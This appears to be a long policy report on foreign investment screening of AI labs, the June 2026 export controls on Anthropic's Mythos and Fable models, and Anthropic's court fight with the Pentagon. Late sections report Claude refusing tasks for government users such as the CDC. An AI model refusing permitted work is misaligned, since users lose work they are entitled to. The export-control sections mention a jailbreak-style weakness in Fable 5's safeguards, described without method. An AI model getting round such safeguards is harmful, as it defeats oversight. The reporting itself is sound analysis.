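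CFIUS reviews a transaction, usually once, and can stop it. A FOCI review assesses whether a contractor is fit to hold a clearance, and it continues for as long as the contractor has one. The contractor has to report changes, including ones that involve no sale of shares, such as a large new foreign loan. The agency can't stop anyone from buying the company, but it can take away the clearance, and the company then loses its classified work. The two systems also overlap. A foreigner who invests in a sensitive company only through an entity that already has a clearance and one of the stronger FOCI agreements doesn't have to file under CFIUS's critical-technology rule.

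SpaceX makes spy satellites for the Pentagon, so foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) matters to it. But an AI lab that only licenses its model to a cleared contractor may not need its own clearance.

### Three investors under these rules

Suppose a state fund buys 1% of Anthropic's shares purely for the return, which would cost about $11 billion at the listing price. The fund gets no control, board seat or technical information, so CFIUS has no jurisdiction over the purchase. The stake is also below the 5% threshold on the FOCI form. If Anthropic let the fund send an observer to board meetings, CFIUS could review the same 1% stake, because the right to observe is enough to give it jurisdiction over an investment in a sensitive company.

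An allied company that owns 13% of a lab, as SoftBank does of OpenAI, is above the 10% line for passive investors but doesn't necessarily have control. If it had no board seat or special rights, CFIUS probably couldn't review the investment. A seat still wouldn't give it control, as in the code's 13% example, but CFIUS could then review the investment because SoftBank is Japanese. A British company that met the conditions for an excepted investor could take the same seat without a review. If the lab had a clearance, it would have to report the 13% holder on its FOCI form, and would probably need a board resolution or, if the holder had a seat, a security control agreement.

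The hardest of the three is an investor that has no votes but works closely with the lab's engineers. For example, a foreign chip company might buy non-voting shares and help the lab make its models run faster. Non-voting shares are still an investment, so CFIUS could review the purchase if it gave the chip company important technical information. But if the company got that information under a separate supply contract that it would have signed anyway, its lawyers could argue that the investment didn't provide the access. If the company bought no shares, CFIUS would have nothing to review, and only export controls would limit what the company's engineers could learn.

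SK Telecom's feedback on Claude's answers was probably less sensitive than this, since its experts could give it without learning how Claude was built.

### Chinese money in SpaceX

Iqbaljit Kahlon, an investor close to SpaceX's leadership, said in court testimony reported by the investigative newsroom ProPublica that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors because it is a defence contractor, but found them "acceptable" if they came through offshore entities. The money went to companies in places such as the Cayman Islands and then into American funds that held SpaceX shares. US senators Warren and Kim asked the Pentagon about the arrangement in their *Letter to the Department of Defense on Chinese Investment in SpaceX*.

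In June 2026 ProPublica published details from an investor list that a Delaware court had unsealed. At least a dozen investors in funds run by Kahlon's firm, Tomales Bay Capital, had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. Each had invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. An entity owned by David Su, who co-founded a Beijing venture capital firm, invested $15 million in 2020. Su's firm had backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX, two of which the US government put under sanctions. At SpaceX's 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion, $15 million would have bought less than 0.05% of the company.

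Using an offshore company doesn't by itself exempt an investor from CFIUS review. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, the committee examines an investor's whole chain of ownership, and Congress gave it power over arrangements designed to evade review. Investing through an American fund makes more difference. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, a foreign investor can sit on a fund's advisory board without bringing the investment under review, as long as the fund's manager is not a foreign person and runs the fund alone. The investor must also be unable to control the fund's decisions, dismiss the manager or see non-public technical information.

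These investments could therefore have been legal, and there is no general ban on Chinese investment in American military contractors. Their legality depends on what the investors learned. In 2021 Kahlon offered a potential Chinese investor quarterly business updates, visits to SpaceX and interviews with its chief financial officer, according to minutes of the meeting. The updates and interviews may have covered only finances, but a visit could reveal more. The firm's lawyer said investors received only fund financials, that most or all of those on the list weren't citizens of any foreign adversary, and that some didn't live at the addresses shown. Su's firm said he was a Singapore citizen who had received no non-public information.

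The offer is evidence of what Kahlon was willing to promise, but it doesn't show what any investor saw. Even so, SpaceX seems to have treated the offshore route as a solution, though it doesn't change whose money it is or what that person might learn. After SpaceX merged with xAI, any of these investors who kept their interests also owned a small part of a frontier lab.

### The conditions on SoftBank's purchase of Sprint

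CFIUS approves most deals, sometimes on conditions that the companies accept in a national security agreement. SoftBank signed one in 2013, when it bought 78% of Sprint, then the third-largest American mobile operator, for $21.6 billion.

The deal plainly gave SoftBank control. Officials were more worried about Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, than about Japan. SoftBank used Huawei's equipment in its network in Japan, and Clearwire, a wireless company that Sprint was buying, also had Huawei equipment in its network. Under the agreement, the US government could review Sprint's choice of some network suppliers and require it to remove certain equipment from Clearwire's network by the end of 2016. Sprint also had to give a board seat to a government-approved independent security director. The job went to Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the country's top military officer.

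SoftBank kept the votes and profits from its Sprint shares, but CFIUS's conditions restricted what Sprint could buy and gave the US government a trusted person on the board. CFIUS had used a share purchase to change Sprint's supply chain, much as American officials and Microsoft later did with G42.

CFIUS can enforce such agreements long after a deal closes. T-Mobile, whose majority owner is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed one in 2018 for its merger with Sprint. In 2024 CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty because T-Mobile had failed to prevent or promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data. But open-ended conditions may become less common because the 2025 policy favours specific steps that a company can finish by a deadline.

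SoftBank's much smaller stake in OpenAI may never have given CFIUS the grounds to intervene that the Sprint purchase did. A 2025 agreement made part of SoftBank's payment conditional on OpenAI's reorganisation, and the legal definition of control includes the power to decide important matters such as a reorganisation. But OpenAI could refuse the money and keep its existing structure, so the condition gave SoftBank influence over the decision and probably not the power to make it.

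### What outsiders know about reviews of the labs

The public knows Sprint's conditions because Sprint disclosed them to its shareholders. CFIUS reviews are confidential by law. The committee generally can't disclose what companies file, or even confirm that they have filed, without the companies' consent. Its annual public report gives totals by country and industry without naming the deals. The main exception to this confidentiality is a formal decision by the president, which is public.

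The lack of an announcement about a CFIUS review of a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI is therefore not evidence that no review happened. An investor could have filed and received approval, perhaps with conditions, or concluded that it didn't have to file. It could also have given up a right, such as an observer seat, to avoid a review. The public announcement of the investment would look the same in each case.

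CFIUS can force a foreign investor to sell its shares even after a deal has closed. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had made a Saudi Aramco venture fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Sam Altman had personally backed. The fund had led a $25 million round in the company the year before. The public learned of the forced sale from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

### Gaps in screening

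The biggest gap in screening is labs' dependence on data centres owned by foreign companies. CFIUS reviews purchases of American businesses and some property near sensitive sites, but a foreign company that builds a new data centre and rents it to a lab usually buys no existing business. A review of SoftBank's shares in OpenAI, for example, wouldn't necessarily cover OpenAI's lease on the planned complex in Ohio. In its 2025 policy, the US government promised to seek stronger powers over new building projects, but mainly to deal with adversaries, so a Japanese landlord would probably not be the target.

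Data centres abroad are further outside the committee's reach. If OpenAI rents capacity from G42 in Abu Dhabi, CFIUS has no transaction to review, because nobody has invested in an American business. The government can still attach conditions to the chip exports. CFIUS also has nothing to review when a foreign government becomes a lab's largest customer.

The rules also leave a gap for foreigners who invest through a fund manager, as some did at SpaceX. The rules are based on the assumption that a passive investor who sees no technical information can do little harm. That makes sense if the concern is stolen technology, but less sense if the concern is the soft power Amodei worried about, because a state could have that through a venture fund without any rights in the lab.

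A stock-market listing gives foreign investors a third route. CFIUS can review purchases on an exchange if they give the buyer control or special rights, but an ordinary purchase of listed shares gives neither. Banks refused orders for SpaceX's IPO from clients in mainland China and Hong Kong because of "regulatory and compliance risks", according to OODA Loop's *Chinese, HK Investors Banned From SpaceX IPO on Security Grounds*. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms* (2026) reported that OpenAI was likely to do the same when it listed.

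In November, Anthropic's banks also excluded Chinese investors from its IPO. Several of them cited the US rules on arms exports, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026). Those rules mainly govern who can receive weapons and military technology, and buying a few listed shares transfers neither, so the banks were probably being cautious. The exclusion applied only to the initial sale, so once trading began, a Chinese investor with a foreign brokerage account could buy Anthropic's shares from any seller.

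That may not matter much, because such a buyer would get negligible voting power and no information that Anthropic hasn't published.

### Japan, South Korea, the UK and China

Other governments draw the lines in different places.

| Country | Main trigger for screening | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Buying 1% or more of a listed company in a sensitive industry | Passive investors can get an exemption, but state-owned ones face stricter terms |
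| South Korea | A foreign takeover of a company with "national core technology" | A separate 49% limit on foreign ownership of major telecom companies |
| United Kingdom | Buying more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI | A deal that needed approval and didn't get it is legally void |
| China | Gaining control of a company in an important technology industry, or any investment in the arms industry | Investors can't appeal against the decision |

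Japan has by far the lowest threshold, which it cut from 10% to 1% in 2020. A foreign state fund might have to notify the Japanese government before buying 1% of a Japanese software company, whereas the main US rule for state-backed investors doesn't apply below 25%. The Japanese exemption resembles the American idea of a passive investor, since investors who use it must not join the board or access secret technology.

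Britain's government can also call in smaller purchases for review if they give an investor "material influence", and it has up to five years to do so if it wasn't told about the deal. South Korea's limit on foreign ownership of telecom companies is simpler because it applies regardless of the investor's motives. Foreigners could buy only about another 10% of SK Telecom before reaching it.

China's system also has an offshore gap. Foreigners can't directly own many kinds of Chinese internet business, so companies such as Alibaba have raised money abroad through Cayman Islands companies. Foreign shareholders own the Cayman company, which has contracts with the licensed Chinese business but doesn't own it. The Chinese government tolerated this for two decades because Chinese companies needed capital. SpaceX similarly accepted Chinese investors who came through the Cayman Islands.

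## Access to a model compared with a share in the company: the Mythos case of June 2026

CFIUS mostly looks at what an investor could decide or learn through its stake. In June 2026 the White House objected instead to a foreign shareholder's access to a model. SK Telecom, which owns 0.2% to 0.3% of Anthropic, had access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic kept from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. SK Telecom's shares gave it no right to use the model, and it kept them after losing access.

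### Shares, use, secrets and weights

A foreign company or government can get four quite different things from a lab.

| What it has | What a foreign power could do with it | Whether the lab can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Earn a return, and perhaps some goodwill at the lab | Generally not |
| Use of a model | Get the model's help, including with finding flaws to attack, and copy some of its abilities | Yes, but not the answers it has already given |
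| Technical secrets | Build similar models sooner | No |
| Model weights | Run and alter the model without the lab's safeguards | No |

Most users send requests over the internet to a model running on the lab's computers and receive only its answers. The lab can record the requests, refuse some of them and close a user's account. Someone who has the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, and the lab can't see how they use it. Technical secrets, such as training methods, don't let anyone run the existing model, but they could help a government's engineers build the next one.

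Access to a model can be more dangerous than a share in the company that costs far more. A state fund could spend $10 billion on Anthropic's shares without learning how to break into a power grid, while a spy agency with Mythos might find a flaw that lets it in within a week. The agency would still know about the flaw if Anthropic closed its account. A user can also train another model on a model's answers, which is called distillation. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) mentioned distillation as a risk if China got access to Mythos.

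### How SK Telecom got Mythos and lost it

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders find software flaws before attackers did. About 50 organisations received an early version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, and used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose ones where an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

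Anthropic declined to name the new members, but SK Telecom announced on 4 June that it was one. Samsung and SK hynix had joined too, and South Korea's science ministry took part through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), as 강 (2026) reported in *SKT, '프로젝트 글래스윙' 합류···'삼전·하이닉스'와 동승*.

The companies' own announcements document the case up to this point, but the account of how SK Telecom lost its access comes mainly from unnamed officials. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, two of them told The Washington Post that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations to approve, then added about 50 more without promptly saying so. *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026) adds that Anthropic didn't identify the extra organisations for several days, that officials began to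 consider export controls, and that they also found a South Korean telecom company with suspected ties to China.

WIRED later identified the company as SK Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, the White House asked Anthropic to end the company's access, and Anthropic did so immediately. WIRED's sources said nobody had threatened export controls at that stage. This and the Post's account can both be true if officials discussed the controls among themselves without telling Anthropic.

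It's less clear whether SK Telecom was one of the 50 late additions. Asia Business Daily's account says the discovery came during the check of those additions, but Kim's wording would also fit a company on the original list. If it was on that list, the government had approved SK Telecom before objecting to it. The original list and the late additions total about 160, so together they may be the 150 or so new members that Anthropic announced.

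### What SK Telecom does in China

SK Telecom replied that the anonymous claims lacked verified facts and that there was no basis for linking it to China. Its present business there is very small. Tom's Hardware found that it had about $1.9 million of Chinese revenue in 2024 and seven employees in the country, compared with total annual revenue of roughly $13 billion.

SK Telecom used to have much larger interests in China. In 2004 it formed a joint venture called UNISK with China Unicom, a state-owned mobile operator. Two years later it bought $1 billion of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which became a stake of about 6.6%. It sold the stake in 2009 for $1.3 billion but kept an interest in UNISK, worth roughly $17 million according to its 2025 filing with American regulators. SK Telecom therefore does have some ties to China, but they look too small and too old to explain the White House's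 alarm.

Tom's Hardware traced the concern to SK Group as a whole, which has large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. But that doesn't explain why the accounts of the withdrawal mention only SK Telecom, since SK hynix belongs to the same group, makes memory chips in China and joined Glasswing at the same time. Officials may have had intelligence about SK Telecom that they didn't share, worried more about a telecom network than a chip maker, or been inconsistent.

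Hackers could also have used SK Telecom to reach the model even if the company was trustworthy. In April 2025 it disclosed a leak of SIM-card data that affected all 23 million of its users, according to a news report reproduced by the US trade representative's office. None of the officials in these accounts gave the leak as a reason for withdrawing access, but a company that had recently suffered one had good reason to use a defensive tool and was also a risky place to put it.

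### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give either version to foreign nationals without a licence. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* noted that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

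Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw the letter, report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the official reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

People around the administration gave other explanations for the order. Amazon had told the government that its researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that Dario Amodei had called the weakness a minor risk and refused to fix it. Anthropic said other public models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Albergotti's single unnamed source said the order was also partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White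 House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

People on the two sides also disagreed about whether the government had wanted Fable 5 released. An administration official told Axios that officials had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Neither spoke on the record, so it's hard to know whom to believe.

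### How an export control applies to a model

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign persons. Sending an item abroad is an export, sending it on from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to a new user within a foreign country is an in-country transfer.

The rules also cover "deemed exports", in which nothing leaves the United States. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian employee on a temporary visa, the law treats that as an export to Canada, because she could take the knowledge home. Permanent residents of the United States generally don't count as foreign persons under this rule. Lutnick's order applied the same idea to the models, so Anthropic needed a licence even to let such an employee use Fable 5 inside the United States.

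He imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. This is much faster than writing a rule for the whole industry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) set out the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave. The first is a 2018 law that lets the department put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

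Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all, which weakened the department's legal position. The department had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. A user in Seoul who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model stays on Anthropic's computers. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't already have that power. A rule published in January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced, had covered only model weights.

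Treating use of a model like possession of it makes some sense when the danger comes from the model's answers. A foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in American software doesn't need the weights if it can use Mythos to find them. But a licence requirement designed for shipments works badly for an online service. If a lab had 60 million foreign users and its nationality check stopped 99% of them, 600,000 would still get in, and each could be a violation. Because breaking the order carried criminal penalties, Anthropic had good reason to shut the models off for everyone.

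### How the controls ended

Commerce removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Until then, some of those staff had presumably been barred from a model they had helped to build. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

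He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. His letter relied on three commitments by Anthropic, as described by Spencer Fane and by Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*:

- to look for security risks in its models and deal with them
- to work with the government on how it releases current and future models
- to tell the government about malicious activity involving the models

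Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. The second commitment is the broadest because it covers models that don't exist yet.

Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised to let government testers try important new models and their safeguards before wide release, to report serious ways around those safeguards quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The company had already added a filter that, in more than 99% of cases, blocked the technique Amazon had reported, but the filter also caused harmless requests to be refused more often.

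Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. The government therefore kept some say over who could use Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic didn't mention SK Telecom in its announcement.

OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a formal order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 first to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. Mayer Brown reported that the government had asked for this, without naming the developer. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, identified it as OpenAI. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks, and Axios reported that it considered such government reviews unsustainable. The request did less damage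 than the order Anthropic received because it came before the public launch, so nobody lost a model they were already using.

### Whether SK Telecom caused the controls

The case for blaming SK Telecom is that the unnamed officials said they had been considering controls because of the organisations that Anthropic added, and that the order came within days of SK Telecom's removal. According to Kim, the episode had also shaken officials' confidence in Anthropic's ability to protect sensitive technology. They may have been less willing to accept its reassurances when Amazon's report arrived.

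But the administration had held off on the controls after Anthropic withdrew SK Telecom's access, as Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*. If SK Telecom had been the main problem, withdrawing its access should have solved it. The order came only after Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and it didn't mention SK Telecom. The order also seems to have covered a different model from the one SK Telecom had used. SK Telecom joined Glasswing on or before 4 June, when the project used Mythos Preview, and had probably lost access by the time Mythos 5 came out on 9 June.

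The order's worldwide ban also makes more sense as a response to a public model whose safeguards officials didn't trust than as a response to a dispute over one customer. They had already shown they could get a company removed by asking. OpenAI's case supports this reading, since officials also wanted GPT-5.6 limited to approved users, and SK Telecom isn't known to be an OpenAI shareholder.

SK Telecom's access was therefore probably a contributing cause, because it made officials trust Anthropic less. They might otherwise have given the company longer to fix Fable 5. The immediate cause was Amazon's report, without which officials would probably have left the models online, at least for the time being.

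There is even less reason to blame SK Telecom's stake in Anthropic. The officials objected to SK Telecom's alleged ties to China and to Anthropic's slowness in naming the organisations it had added. None of them is reported to have asked SK Telecom to sell its stake. They would have had the same objections to a South Korean carrier with the same alleged ties and no shares in Anthropic.

Amazon, an American company, was the investor with the clearest effect on the controls. Its Anthropic shares generally carry no vote, but its warning led to the loss of Anthropic's best product for more than two weeks. Amazon resells Claude, so it lost business too, and a company that finds a security flaw has good reasons to report it. The warning therefore doesn't show that Amazon meant to harm Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

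### Whether its shares got SK Telecom access

Three of the four Korean participants that 강 named were Anthropic shareholders. SK Telecom had been an investor since 2023, and Samsung and SK hynix had joined Anthropic's funding round in May, just before the June expansion. This overlap could suggest that investing in Anthropic is a good way for a Korean company to get access to Mythos.

KISA is the exception, a government agency that gained access with no known investment in Anthropic. Most of the other participants can't have been major investors either, since Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total number of participants at about 200, and Anthropic named only some thirty investors in the May round. State funds from the Gulf and Singapore had invested in Anthropic, so companies from there would have been obvious candidates if access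 had depended on owning shares. 강 didn't mention Singapore or any Gulf state among the countries joining in June, though he didn't list them all.

The overlap among the Korean companies could be due to their size. Samsung and SK hynix make chips that computers all over the world depend on, and SK Telecom is South Korea's largest mobile operator, so a security programme would want them for much the same reasons an AI company would want them as partners. Anthropic also said it was looking for communications companies, which its first group had largely lacked.

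SK Telecom fits Anthropic's criteria less well than the chip makers do. Anthropic thought that, for most of its partners, an attack could affect 100 million people. SK Telecom has only 23 million users, although an attack on a mobile network can also hurt people who aren't its customers. SK Telecom had been an investor in Anthropic and a business partner for three years, which may well have helped it onto the list.

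Comparing SK Telecom with KT, another big South Korean carrier, would be more revealing. If KT had applied and met the same security requirements, but Anthropic had turned it down, SK Telecom's investment would look much more important. KT said only that an internal review had found no issues on its side. LG Uplus, the third big carrier, said it had never applied, even though another part of LG had invested in Anthropic. It seems that companies didn't need to be investors to get Mythos, though investing may have helped SK Telecom a little.

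### How allies and customers reacted

The order did not distinguish between friendly and hostile countries. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else. According to Axios, the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world and left them uncertain about what would happen next, which matters for any alliance that relies on American models.

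Bracy noted in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that European policymakers responded within days. South Korea's government was more cautious and said it was assessing the situation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*. The government kept working with Anthropic. On 17 June, with both models still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with the science ministry. The memorandum named SK Telecom, which had lost access to Mythos, as one of Anthropic's local partners.

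More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, partly because defenders had lost a tool for finding flaws. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers.

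Other customers had a more practical problem, because an American company with a few foreign engineers could no longer assume that all its employees would be allowed to use the same model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

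## What it means for a company to be aligned with democratic governments

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, but Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court in late November over an older dispute about what the US military may do with Claude. Both sides claim to be defending American democracy, and both may be sincere, because "aligned with democratic governments" can mean at least three things.

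The simplest form of alignment is compliance, where a company does what the present government asks. Constitutional alignment means serving a democracy's lasting interests, including the limits its constitution puts on officials. Coalition alignment means siding with a group of democracies against their rivals, at present mostly China.

A company can meet one of these standards and fail another. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency asked telephone companies for records of their customers' calls without a court order. AT&T supplied them and a smaller company, Qwest, refused, according to a 2006 report in USA Today. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that a later version of the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised. Qwest probably served the constitution better by refusing than AT&T did by complying.

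A company can also comply with its own government and still weaken the position of democracies, as Nvidia may have done by selling chips to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers there in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had lobbied for such sales and broke no rule by making them, but critics in Congress objected that the chips would help China catch up.

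Defying a government doesn't prove constitutional alignment either. A company can refuse a lawful and sensible request because it is worried about its reputation or because its managers are wrong.

### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual rules for them to permit uses such as offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could identify a target and launch a strike without a person's decision.

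The Pentagon accepted both limits for some time. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and its security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

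Dario Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill, a judgement about the product that could change as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", which is a complaint about the law.

The cost of labour used to limit surveillance even where the law didn't. If an analyst needed ten minutes to profile one person from location and purchase records that the government can buy from data brokers, profiling 250 million adults would take about 42 million hours, or more than 20,000 analysts working for a year. At ten cents a person, a model could do the same job for $25 million. Congress may never have forbidden such a project because nobody could have afforded it.

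Limiting use to what is "lawful" gives little protection in that case. But a company that forbids what the law allows is making a rule that legislators chose not to make or have not yet made.

### How the dispute escalated

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The Pentagon was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to the military or as essential to it.

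Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" on the draft contract.

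No American company had received the label before, as the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier ruling. The label's legal effect was narrower than Hegseth had announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool for writing military software. But the designation did bar Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's sensitive systems, directly or as a subcontractor.

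### The government's case

Much of the government's case is about who decides how a democracy fights. Voters choose a president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress can investigate both, but nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company can criticise the government or decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal.

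The practical worry is that a tool might fail when soldiers need it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. A commander with thirty seconds to respond to an attack can't make that call, and the company's good intentions don't help.

Some of Anthropic's restrictions are also built into the model. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles the company calls a constitution, and that restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. A new contract wouldn't necessarily change this behavior. The Pentagon can test a model before using it, but only in a tiny fraction of the situations a war might produce.

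Anthropic's main answer, which its lawyer gave at the hearing in May, was that the Pentagon could just buy a different model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the Pentagon also buys products from contractors who build Claude into them, so declining to renew its own contract wouldn't have removed Claude from its systems. This is probably the best argument for a formal exclusion rather than an ordinary decision not to buy.

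The facts supported some of these worries better than others. Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude, and it can't change or shut off a model once the military has it. The government dropped its earlier suggestion of a back door. The refusals on record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix them. An Anthropic executive had apparently asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

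The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a future model to reflect its moral views. That is possible, but a rival lab could do the same, and Anthropic had stated its disagreement openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government seems to have a strong case for choosing another supplier, but a considerably weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat.

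### Why two courts reached opposite results

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | Judge Rita Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, 2–1 |
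| Winner | Anthropic, on all but one of its main claims | The Pentagon |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's speech | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Too late | Fair |

The difference comes partly from the wording of the two laws. Under section 3252, the danger must come from an adversary, and an American company that argues openly with its customer is hard to describe as one. The 2018 law covers anyone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

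The appeals judges disagreed about whether that requires bad intent. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao said it didn't. They read "manipulate" as to control skilfully and "deny" as to decline to allow, so what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to stop deceptive acts by "nefarious actors" and that the majority's reading makes any contractor a supply-chain risk if it is willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

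CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, has an interest in the outcome, but Henderson's point is serious. If a mapping company licensed its maps to the army for disaster relief only and said it would enforce the licence, the army could plausibly exclude it as a security risk under the majority's reading, even though nobody would suspect it of sabotage.

The two courts disagreed about free speech even though they considered much the same events, so differences in wording can't explain the disagreement. The government may not punish a company for its opinions, so each court had to decide what had caused the designation. The majority found that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon kept negotiating after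 Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when he turned down the contract term.

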